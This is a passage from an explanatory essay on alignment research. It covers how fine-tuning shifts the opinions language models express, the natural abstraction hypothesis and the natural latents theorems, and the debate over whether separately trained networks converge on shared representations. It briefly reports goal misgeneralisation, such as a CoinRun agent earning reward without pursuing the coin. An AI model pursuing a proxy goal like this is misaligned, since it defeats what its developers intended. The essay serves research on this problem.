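Language models go through more stages than these agents, and some of their values also persist. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the opinions that models expressed on topics such as immigration. Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions quickly. In one small Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the same model on a different dataset made it more supportive of immigration instead.

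Developers often follow this with preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of a better and a worse answer. It usually changed the models' opinions much less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the two answers in standard datasets tend to express similar values, so training on them does little to change the model's opinions. When they built pairs with clearly different values, preference optimisation could change those opinions. Much of the opinions' persistence is therefore like that of red in the worked example, where the second stage didn't involve the feature.

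Values can also persist when the later training involves them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned eleven copies of a Llama model, each on a different mix of typical Democratic and Republican survey answers. The resulting copies ranged from always siding with the Republican answers to almost always siding with the Democratic ones. The researchers then trained them further with several methods and new mixes of answers.

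A second round of supervised fine-tuning largely erased the effect of the first. A roughly balanced mix of answers from both sides made a copy side with each party about equally often, whatever its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a chosen answer more probable than a rejected one, preserved much more of the original preference. A balanced mix left the copies close to where they had started, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of answers from the other side to reach an even split.

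Some copies never became balanced under any mix when their training included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares the rewards of several answers sampled from the model. Liu and colleagues note that GRPO provides little training signal when nearly all of these samples are the same. They offer this as an explanation for why the order of DPO and GRPO affected how far a model exaggerated the imbalance in its training data. It could also help explain why strong preferences persist, since a model that almost never gives the other party's answer is rarely rewarded for it. This resembles blocking in that earlier training reduces later learning, but here the rewards favour a different answer from the one the model already gives.

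Brown and Young's model also implies that an agent's past affects further training only through its current values. Two agents with the same values for every object would respond to a new goal in the same way, however they acquired those values. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports evidence against this for language models. After supervised fine-tuning, its models were matched on instruction-following, refusals and capability. Identical further training still made them diverge, depending on the text used in the last part of their pre-training. The matching covered only those three kinds of behaviour, so the models may already have differed in others.

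## What is a natural abstraction, and when must two learners share one?

The last two sections gave explanations based on the learner's kernel, optimiser or training history. The natural abstraction hypothesis is that learners should converge on the same concepts because of a property of the world, namely that only some ways of summarising it are useful.

An abstraction in this sense is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail but keeps what we need to predict other things. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox we need only one number, the angle the gear has turned through.

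### Three claims in one

John Wentworth, the AI alignment researcher who proposed the hypothesis, divided it into three claims in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021):

- For most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
- A wide variety of learners learn and use approximately the same summaries.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.

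These claims can fail separately. Compact summaries of the world might exist but be found by only some learners, or learners might converge on summaries that people never use. Wentworth treats the first and third claims as empirical and hopes to prove theorems about the second.

Wentworth's interest in the question comes from the fact that people care about things like trees, cars and other people, rather than about arrangements of particles. An AI system with the same concepts would at least be able to represent the things we care about. (Whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction is a further question.)

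In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023) split the hypothesis into nine claims. One is that learners use a roughly discrete set of abstractions. A gear's speed and temperature are both useful quantities, but a learner could also track any weighted sum of the two. If learners used arbitrary mixtures like this, they might share no concepts.

Another of the nine claims is that general-purpose learners can learn any natural abstraction when they need it. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it, but will form one after seeing a few examples. The hypothesis therefore allows two learners to have different concepts at a given time, as long as both draw their concepts from the same set of natural abstractions.

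### Information that survives a long journey

The hypothesis grew out of a series of posts that Wentworth wrote in 2020, which *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* describes. In the early versions, an abstraction was the information about a system that is still relevant far away. Suppose some balls bounce around in a box without losing energy. Any small error in our estimate of their positions grows with each collision, so we soon can't tell where any particular ball is. But we still know the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box, because collisions don't change these. A far more intelligent observer would be little better at predicting the positions, unless it knew the starting positions almost perfectly and could simulate every collision.

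Wentworth's telephone theorem, from 2021, makes this idea more precise. It applies when information about a system passes through a series of layers, each of which depends only on the one before, like a message whispered along a row of people. No layer can contain more information about the original message than the previous one, so the amount must level off, possibly at zero. Only information that the layers pass on perfectly lasts forever. For example, if each person passes on a yes-or-no message incorrectly 1% of the time, then after 100 steps the message is right only 57% of the time, and 0.013 of the original 1 bit of information remains.

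Wentworth later focused on information that many parts of a system share. We can work out a gear's speed from any small patch of it, but we can't work out one atom's exact velocity from a distant patch. To isolate the shared information, we can erase one part of a system, fill it in at random with probabilities set by the other parts, and repeat this for different parts. After many rounds, the only information left about the original state is what more than one part contained.

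Neither approach worked well for finite systems. Jenner and colleagues, who wrote out a full proof of the telephone theorem, point out that it only describes what happens at infinite distance. A gear's speed matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy, so it would not count as an abstraction in that limit. The main result about erasing and refilling also required infinitely many variables, so it doesn't directly apply to a concept like "window", since there are only finitely many windows. Wentworth agreed that this was a serious gap and that the finite case was harder than expected.

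*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a definition that works for as few as two parts of a finite system and allows for small errors.

### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a gas in a sealed container has settled to an even temperature. Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the exact states of two well-separated chunks of the gas, meaning the positions and velocities of all their molecules. If we don't know the temperature, the two states are correlated, because finding fast molecules in one chunk makes fast molecules in the other more likely. Temperature explains this correlation. It is a latent variable (or latent), a quantity in our model of the world that we don't observe directly but that explains what we do observe.

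A latent Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂ if they are independent once we know its value:

P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) × P(*X*₂ | Λ)

Temperature does this because, once we know it, we learn nothing more about one chunk by examining the other.

A latent is redundant if each part determines it without the other. There must be functions *f*₁ and *f*₂ such that

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

Temperature also very nearly meets this condition, since we can measure it accurately in either chunk. A natural latent is one that meets both conditions.

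The conditions have opposing effects. Suppose two photographs, taken on different days, each show the colour of the same car and that day's weather. The car is equally likely to be black, brown, white or yellow, and the weather each day is equally likely to be sunny or rainy.

| Latent | Size | Mediates? | Redundant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the car is dark or light | 1 bit | No | Yes |
| The car's colour | 2 bits | Yes | Yes |
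| The colour and the first day's weather | 3 bits | Yes | No |

A mediator has to include everything the photographs have in common, and a redundant latent can include only what they have in common. Only the colour meets both conditions, whatever names we give the four colours.

### Why a mediator determines everything redundant

Wentworth and Lorell's central result is that if one latent Λ mediates between the parts and another latent Λ′ is redundant, then Λ determines Λ′.

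If Λ′ takes separate values, such as "dark" and "light", we can prove this in a few lines. Let *p* be the probability that Λ′ is "dark" given a fixed value of Λ. We can read Λ′ from either photograph. The photographs are independent given Λ, so the probability that both readings are "dark" is *p* × *p*. But the two readings always agree, so this probability is also *p*. Therefore *p* = *p*², so *p* is either 0 or 1, which means that Λ determines Λ′.

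A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. This makes it the smallest mediator, since any other contains all of its information and possibly more. It is also a mediator itself, so it determines every redundant latent, which makes it the largest redundant latent. Two natural latents for the same parts therefore determine each other, which means they contain the same information even if the labels differ.

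In practice, the conditions usually hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the redundancy error by the entropy of the latent given one part, which is our average remaining uncertainty about it in bits. (A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit.) The mediation error is the amount of information that the parts still share once we know the latent. If these errors are ε_red and ε_med, the remaining uncertainty about Λ′ given Λ is at most

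ε_med + 2ε_red

They illustrate this with a coin of unknown bias, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with a second batch of 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, so ε_med is 0. The first median is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median.

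The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is close to ½. After 1,000 flips, Carol knows the bias to within about 0.03 in either direction, so she is unsure of the other median for about 6% of the possible biases. Her uncertainty is roughly 1 bit for those biases, which averages to about 0.06 bits over all possible biases. The exact calculation gives 0.058. According to the theorem, the bias determines the first median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits.

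This bound is quite loose. Once we know the bias, the second batch gives no further information about the first. Our uncertainty about the first median given the bias is therefore at most our uncertainty given the second batch, which is 0.058 bits. Calculating it directly gives about 0.041 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because two batches with mostly heads usually have more in common, such as both being about 90% heads. The bias is a better candidate, but no finite batch can determine it exactly, so we would have to round it, for example to one of ten equal ranges. By a rough calculation, one batch then leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the range, and the range does not explain about 1 of the 3.9 bits that the batches share.

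Finer rounding would explain more but would be harder to read from one batch. Longer batches don't remove this trade-off, although they make the errors smaller relative to everything the batches have in common. Exact temperature has the same problem, so it is only approximately a natural latent.

### When translation is guaranteed

Suppose two learners, Alice and Bob, have probabilistic models of the world that make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂. Alice explains the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂ with a latent Λᴬ, and Bob explains it with a latent Λᴮ. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

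If Alice's latent is natural, then it is redundant. Bob's latent is a mediator, so it determines hers by the previous theorem.

To prove the other direction, suppose Alice has this guarantee. Bob might use *X*₁ as his latent. This is a valid mediator because, once *X*₁ is known, it has no remaining variation to correlate with *X*₂. Alice's guarantee covers this case, so *X*₁ must determine her latent. Bob might also use *X*₂, so *X*₂ must determine her latent too. Her latent is therefore redundant, and since it also mediates, it is natural.

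In the car example, Alice might use the colour and the first day's weather, while Bob uses the colour and the second day's weather. Both latents explain everything the photographs have in common, but neither is a function of the other. If Alice drops the weather, she can always recover her latent from Bob's. Bob isn't guaranteed to be able to recover his from hers, because his may still contain information that hers doesn't.

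### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two parts, though they can disagree about everything else. It only guarantees that their latents match in the situations those predictions cover, which limits how far it applies to goal misgeneralisation. Suppose every object in training is either a red disc or a blue square, and *X*₁ and *X*₂ are two views of the same object. Alice's latent is "red" and Bob's is "round". Both can be natural latents, and each is a function of the other, because an object in training is red exactly when it is round. But Alice and Bob will still disagree about whether a red square belongs with the red discs.

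The two learners must also divide the world into the same parts. Jenner and colleagues give the example of two particles whose positions are either both positive or both negative. The sign is redundant, since we can read it from either position. If we instead describe the same particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, the distance needn't contain any information about the sign, so the redundancy disappears.

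Wentworth replies that physical interactions are local, which favours dividing the world into regions of neighbouring things. How we describe the contents of each region then doesn't matter. This is clearly right, because if we can compute a latent from *X*₁, we can also compute it from any reversible encoding of *X*₁. The preference for local regions is more debatable, since physicists often use quantities that combine distant parts, such as the centre of mass of a large object.

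The division also affects the size of the errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias. A single roll reveals very little about the bias, but 500 rolls give a fairly good estimate. Treating the rolls as two batches of 500 therefore works much better than treating them as 1,000 separate parts.

The theorem also assumes that Bob's latent explains everything the two parts have in common. A network trained only to separate dark cars from light ones may not keep the exact colour, in which case Alice can't recover the colour from it. The assumption fits models that learn to predict their data, such as language models in pre-training, better than it fits the classifiers and maze agents in the earlier sections.

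A natural latent must also exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts, and the parts are independent given that value. Suppose a car is equally likely to be black or white, and that one camera always reports its colour correctly while another is wrong 10% of the time. Every combination of reports is possible, so only a constant is guaranteed to have the same value in both. The reports are still correlated given a constant, so no exact natural latent exists.

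We can still look for an approximate natural latent. Using the first camera's report as the latent gives a redundancy error of 0.47 bits, and using a constant gives a mediation error of 0.53 bits. Neither is small compared with the 1 bit of information in the car's colour. If the second camera were wrong only 0.1% of the time, the redundancy error from using the first report would fall to 0.01 bits. A good natural latent therefore requires the same information to be available very reliably in more than one place.

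### From a possible translation to a learned concept

Even if all these assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and it may be impossible to compute in practice. Jenner and colleagues give the example of cryptographic functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent were an encrypted version of the car's colour, it would still determine Alice's latent, but nobody could translate it in practice. When people say that two systems share a concept, they usually mean that translating between them is fairly easy. Wentworth accepted this criticism in 2023, but the 2025 theorem still doesn't address the difficulty of translation.

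The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent will find a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell give two intuitive reasons to expect that learners often will. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so it suits a system with limited capacity to pass information from one stage of a prediction to the next. It is also the largest redundant latent, so it suits a system that must reason reliably when individual inputs might be wrong.

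These reasons are plausible, but they apply only when training creates the relevant pressure. The CoinRun agent could earn full reward without looking for the coin, so training put little pressure on it to represent the coin, however natural that concept may be. A proof that learners converge would have to show which concepts an algorithm can learn from limited data and computation, and Jenner and colleagues found no such theorem.

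They also point out that the mathematics treats all the redundant information as a single abstraction and doesn't divide it into separate concepts. Suppose objects vary independently in colour and shape, and two views of an object each show both. The natural latent is then the pair of colour and shape. "Red" is a function of this pair, but so are "round", "red or round" and brightness in the green channel. The theory therefore doesn't predict which of these an agent will pursue. Brown and Young's saliency matrix makes such predictions for their mazes, but they had to fit it to the behaviour of trained agents.

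Another gap concerns the first of Wentworth's three claims, that summaries of distant systems are small. Jenner and colleagues note that the theorems don't limit the size of the summaries. Wentworth once described the claim as "basically proven", but later agreed that this was too strong. The theorems add little support for the claim, though there is good everyday evidence for it from examples such as gears, circuits and gases.

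Jenner and colleagues were also concerned that nobody had run major experiments on the hypothesis almost two years after Wentworth announced a project to test it. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the topic full time. The entry also lists related theories, including Sam Eisenstat's "condensation" and the factored space models of Scott Garrabrant and colleagues.

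### Do abstractions depend on the observer?

Learners in the same surroundings may need different concepts if they have different purposes. If one warehouse robot sorts parcels by weight and another sorts the same parcels by destination, each can ignore a property that the other needs. A learner's senses matter too. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) predicts that learners that rely mainly on vision will form different abstractions from those that rely on sonar or smell.

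A defender of natural abstractions can reply that both robots draw on the same set of concepts, and that the first could learn about destinations if its job required it. That reply fits the hypothesis as Jenner and colleagues describe it, but it makes the hypothesis less useful for predicting what a particular system has learned. To predict that, we would also need to know the system's tasks, senses and limitations.

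*An Ontology of Representations* raises a more philosophical objection. It accepts the mathematics of natural latents but disputes that they correspond to features of reality that any capable observer would find. It argues that even temperature and entropy depend on choices that physics doesn't determine. To calculate the entropy of a gas, for example, we have to group its possible microscopic states into cells, and the result depends on the size of the cells.

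This example is weaker than it seems. If we make all the cells larger by the same factor, the entropy of every state falls by the same amount. Temperature depends on how entropy changes with energy, so it stays the same. The argument is more convincing for the choice of large-scale quantities to track, since different choices can lead to quite different descriptions.

The same essay notes that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In a simple gas, it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a gas of photons has no molecules. The definition of a natural latent doesn't require a single basis, though. If molecules and light have reached equilibrium in the same box, we can measure the temperature from either, so it is approximately redundant between them. The essay does show that we need some further reason to treat natural latents from two unconnected systems as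 the same concept.

The essay's point about data is harder to answer. Even all available datasets together would record only what human instruments have measured, sorted into categories that people chose. Two networks trained on this data may therefore agree because both learned about the world through us. That may be enough for them to share many of our concepts, but their agreement isn't good evidence that a learner with very different instruments would share them too.

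*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a weaker claim that takes these objections into account. Learners may converge on an abstraction because they face similar data and pressures, such as the need to save memory, and they may stop converging when these change. In the same way, sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, not because they inherited the shape from a common ancestor. Octopuses also hunt in the sea, but they have no backbone and look very different. On this view, natural latents would be one of several sources of convergence.

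The post illustrates this with work by Fort and colleagues on image classifiers. An ordinary classifier agrees with people about most photographs, but a barely visible change can make it label an apple as a toaster. Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once. To make one of these classifiers mistake a cloud for a mountain, an attacker had to add a dark outline and make the white areas look like snow, which made the picture look more like a mountain to people too. The two kinds of classifier seem to have learned different concepts of a mountain, even though both fit ordinary photographs.

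The two hypotheses predict different results when the learner changes. If a concept mainly reflects the structure of the world, learners with very different designs, senses and training should still arrive at it. If it mainly reflects shared pressures, changing those pressures should produce different concepts. Agreement between similar networks trained on similar photographs fits both hypotheses.

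## Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

Two networks can encode the same information in different ways. One might represent dogs by strong activity in a single unit, and another by a pattern across fifty units. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), networks that differ only in their random seeds develop similar structure but different numerical coordinates. Researchers therefore usually compare how two networks relate inputs to each other, rather than comparing the networks unit by unit.

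### Neighbours and distances

Suppose three networks each represent five images by a single number. The table gives that number, with the image's nearest neighbour in brackets.

| Image | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 (dog) | 0 (dog) | 10 (dog) |
| Dog | 1 (cat) | 2 (horse) | 11 (cat) |
| Horse | 3 (dog) | 3 (dog) | 31 (dog) |
| Car | 10 (truck) | 10 (truck) | 1 (truck) |
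| Truck | 11 (car) | 11 (car) | 0 (car) |

Nearest-neighbour overlap is the average share of neighbours that two networks have in common. The overlap is 0.8 for A and B, which agree on four of the five images, and 1 for A and C, which agree on all five. Unrelated networks would score 0.25 on average, because each image has four possible neighbours. In larger collections, researchers usually compare the *k* nearest neighbours of each of *n* inputs, which makes the chance level *k*/(*n* − 1).

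Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a global measure. For each network, we subtract the average representation from each input's representation, then make a table of the inner products between all pairs of the results. CKA measures how close the two networks' tables are to being proportional, on a scale from 0 to 1. When each image has just one number, CKA is the squared correlation between the two columns, which is 0.99 for A and B but 0.35 for A and C.

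The two measures therefore give different answers about which network is more like A. B has nearly the same layout as A, but a small shift changed the dog's nearest neighbour. In C, every nearest neighbour is the same as in A, but the horse is far from everything else.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) began the current debate by proposing that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what we perceive. The hypothesis resembles Wentworth's claim that many learners find the same summaries, but it concerns whole representations rather than natural latents.

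"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 image networks with different designs, training methods and datasets. The networks that did well on more visual tasks represented images more similarly to each other.

Huh and colleagues then compared models trained only on images with models trained only on text, using 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They gave the pictures to the vision model and the captions to the language model, then checked how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours matched. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The highest overlap was about 0.16, or 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.1 shared neighbours expected by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap between 0.16 and complete overlap is noise or reflects major differences.

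They suggest three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are better at finding the best one, and simplicity bias steers networks towards the same simple solutions. They also give a proof for an idealised case, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations *a* and *b* occurred close together in time. The inner product of their representations then approaches, up to a constant,

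log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*))]

Pointwise mutual information measures how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and words record the same events one-to-one, they have the same co-occurrence statistics, so both networks learn the same inner products between representations. Real captions don't correspond one-to-one with pictures, since many pictures fit "a dog on a beach". Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that more detailed captions increased the overlap between the networks' representations.

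### How network size inflates the scores

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more similar. One reason is that wider models have more dimensions, and the CKA score expected between unrelated networks grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of inputs. The paper's comparisons included up to eight dimensions per input. The other reason is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score by luck. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while two 40-layer models give 1,600.

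To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, so that each picture had a random one, and repeated the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best layers. Let *c* be the score that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceed. If the real score *s* is above *c*, the calibrated score is

(*s* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

and otherwise it is zero.

They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the global layout, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

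*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found higher CKA between language models with random weights than between trained ones. This is another reason to distrust uncalibrated CKA, since much of the agreement it measures may come from the models' design.

### Shared categories, different details

Neighbour overlap can also fall as the number of inputs grows. Among 1,024 captioned pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, so both models find it. Among millions, the vision model may find a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

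Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million while keeping *k* at 10. The overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. When the researchers set *k* to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language stayed stable. The two kinds of model therefore seem to agree on broad categories but organise the details within them differently.

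More detailed captions only partly closed this gap, and the benefit stopped growing at 100 to 250 words. Koepke and colleagues also repeated the original test with newer language models. Models that scored higher on reasoning benchmarks no longer agreed more with vision models, so the trend Huh and colleagues found seems to have levelled off.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures how quickly the overlap falls as the set of images grows from 256 to 16,384. Each time the set doubled, the overlap between vision and language models typically fell by about a third, whereas overlap due to chance would halve. The overlap fell by about 14% between two vision models, and by less than 1% between copies of a small language model trained from different seeds. Shi and colleagues point out that enlarging the set at a fixed *k* compares the models at a finer scale, so the fall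 isn't evidence against agreement at a coarser scale.

### What kind of structure is shared?

Neighbour overlap and CKA differ in two ways. Neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are close, while CKA is global and depends on how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) tries to separate these two differences with a global measure that ignores distances. It compares minimum spanning trees, which join all the inputs with the shortest possible total length of links.

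In the five-image example, network A's tree links cat to dog, dog to horse, horse to car, and car to truck. Network C's tree links car to cat instead of to horse, so the two trees share three of their four links.

Across the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap correlated with neighbour overlap at 0.968 after calibration, and it also generally increased with model size. The researchers then gave less weight to shared links whose relative lengths differed. When a 10% difference in length cut a link's weight to about 0.39, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and tree overlap kept 35%. With a rule ten times as strict, both kept about 6%, and the trend with model size weakened. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

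Shi and colleagues dispute the global part of this conclusion. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. In our example, they make up all three shared links. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap.

### Did calibration remove a real trend?

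Shi and colleagues also questioned Gröger and colleagues' result for CKA. After shuffling, the expected CKA between two layers is

√(*D*₁*D*₂) / (*n* − 1)

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the effective numbers of dimensions over which the layers spread the inputs. With 100 effective dimensions each and 1,024 inputs, this is about 0.10. If we take the highest score over all pairs of layers, the threshold *c* mostly depends on the layers with the most effective dimensions, even if the best real match is between other layers.

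Calibration can reverse a trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.3 with a threshold of 0.1, and a large one scores 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3. Their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.14, so the large model seems less similar even though its original score was higher.

Shi and colleagues found such effects in several families of language models. The table shows the average rank correlation between model size and CKA with vision models.

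| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. The evidence for it is also weak, since LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each. Normalising the data differently reversed the trend for BLOOMZ's middle layers, from 0.70 to −1.00. The trend in neighbour overlap also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92, so even the better-supported local trend depends on the normalisation.

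*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) offers an explanation of why networks might share neighbours but not distances. It proposes that a network represents an object roughly as a sum of directions, one for each of its attributes, such as "animal" or "furry". Different networks assign the same attributes to an object but weight them differently. Objects that share many attributes would then be close together in every network, but the exact distances would vary.

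To test this, they trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. These sparse versions often agreed more between models than the original representations did. Language models and text embedding models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones, as expected if part of the disagreement comes from having too few examples.

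### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks have enough structure in common, we should be able to translate between their representations without knowing which ones correspond. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text embeddings in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that some models produce to represent texts, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

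vec2vec is a translator trained on one model's embeddings of a million passages and another model's embeddings of a million different passages. It maps both sets into a shared space and back out. Training rewards translations that a second network can't distinguish from real embeddings, that return to the original embedding when translated back, and that preserve the inner products between the embeddings of different texts.

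The researchers then checked whether a translated embedding was closer to the correct text than to any of the other 8,191 texts in the batch. For models built on different base networks, this was true in 82% to 100% of cases, compared with almost none without translation. But three of the models were built on the same language model, BERT, and 99% to 100% of their embeddings already matched each other without translation. Some of the similarity between models can therefore come from a common starting point.

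The translator, trained on Wikipedia-based questions and answers, did much worse on medical records. For most pairs of models with different base networks, it found the right record less than 15% of the time. Jha and colleagues also selected the best of several training runs, because the method is unstable. Still, the results on ordinary text show much more detailed agreement than the comparisons between images and captions, at least among text-embedding models.

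### Recurring features and brains

Dravid and colleagues found individual units, which they call Rosetta neurons, that respond to the same visual patterns in different vision models. Lenc and Vedaldi (2015) joined the first layers of one image network to the last layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between. The combined network worked well even when one original network had learned from pictures of objects and the other from pictures of places.

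Early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Many units in early layers detect edges, which are useful for almost any natural image, so finding them in separately trained networks is little evidence that the networks also share concepts such as "dog". Researchers are also more likely to notice and report features they recognise, so the reported features are a biased sample.

Huh and colleagues cite similarities between networks and brains as further evidence. Brains are built very differently from artificial networks, so a shared design would not easily explain a close match. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that whatever makes models agree more with each other should also make them agree more with brains. However, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls the extent of the match controversial, and Gröger and colleagues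 note that the choice of similarity measure can change which model seems most brain-like.

### Where networks fail to converge

Networks that behave almost identically can still have different representations. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared networks trained to recognise handwritten digits on the same data in different orders. In one version of the experiment, the networks' representations differed even though their average accuracies after 10,000 training steps were 98.73% and 98.69%. In the main version, the measured difference between representations was 0.15 after 10,000 steps and 0.19 after 50,000 steps in a smaller set of runs, so longer training didn't seem to remove it.

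Architecture also matters. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) studied models that predict what will happen in five simulated environments. Those that processed images with vision transformers were much more similar to each other than to one that used a ResNet, an older convolutional design. Huh and colleagues say robotics has not yet shown the same convergence as vision and language. They also expect that systems built for one narrow task may not converge, because shortcuts can be enough to do the task.

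Similarity to other networks doesn't guarantee similarity to humans either, as the easily fooled image classifiers in the previous section show.

### The world or the data?

Separately trained networks might learn the same features because they learn about the world through data that people made. Many large language models even train on some of the same web pages.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, varied the overlap in data and the overlap in tasks separately. In some experiments, they trained pairs of networks on the same types of data but changed how many examples the two shared. In others, they trained both networks on the same pictures, each containing a coloured shape and a digit, but changed which properties each network learned to name. One might name the shape and the other the digit, or both might name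 every property.

More overlap in data or tasks generally went with more similar representations, and overlap in both had the strongest effect. This supports the shared-data explanation, but it also fits Huh and colleagues' idea that shared tasks lead to convergence. Removing the overlap doesn't rule out human influence, because two networks with no training examples in common may still have learned from pictures that the same people selected.

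Comparisons between images and text may not fully avoid this problem. Pictures and captions are different kinds of data, but people chose the pictures and decided what to mention in the captions. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) concludes that separating shared training data from shared world structure is still an open problem at the scale of current models.

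Researchers can more easily separate a world from the data that describe it when the world is artificial. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) did this, and models trained on completely different sets of tasks about its world still developed similar representations. However, the researchers had designed all the tasks. Some tasks also made later fine-tuning worse, because the models then represented new entities separately from the ones they already knew.

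We could extend this design by adding "recorders", programs that decide which parts of the world to observe, with which sensors, and how to label them. The two explanations would then predict different results:

| World | Recorders | Prediction if the world causes agreement | Prediction if shared data causes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | High | High |
| Same | Different | High | Low |
| Different | Same | Low | High |

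The networks in each pair should have different architectures, and the researchers should test them on inputs that neither recorder selected, with several values of *k*. A rough real-world version could compare a network trained on photographs taken by people with one trained on sonar or on pictures from cameras pointed in random directions. The answer will probably be a mixture, so the size of the differences would matter more than whether they exist.

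The choice of test inputs matters especially for goal misgeneralisation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores alone can't determine which property of the world a network represents. Like Alice and Bob in the previous section, a network that represents only redness and one that represents only roundness will seem to have the same concept until we test them on red squares and blue discs.

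## If a model has the right concept, will that concept become its goal?

Agreement between networks is about what they represent, whereas goal misgeneralisation is about what they pursue. A hopeful argument connects the two:

1. Models that predict the world well learn most human concepts.
2. What people value is among these concepts, or is a simple combination of them.
3. Further training tends to attach behaviour to concepts that a model already has.
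4. A modest amount of training may therefore be enough to make the right concept the model's goal.

*How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, a recent essay, argues that today's models have to learn early on what people mean by "helpfulness" and "honesty", which makes these concepts more likely to shape the models' motivations. Natural selection could not tie our ancestors' motivations to the concept of genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. The essay accepts that a model can understand a concept without being motivated by it, so the argument depends on how much learning a concept early raises the chance that it will shape the model's motivations.

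### Alignment by default

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) works through the argument in detail. A simulation of every molecule in a forest contains all the facts about its trees, but no simple part of it corresponds to "tree". Many neural networks have a single unit or direction that responds to trees. Wentworth calls this a simple embedding and explains it with the natural abstraction hypothesis. Human values might have a simple embedding too, as a property of people in the way that a branching pattern is a property of trees.

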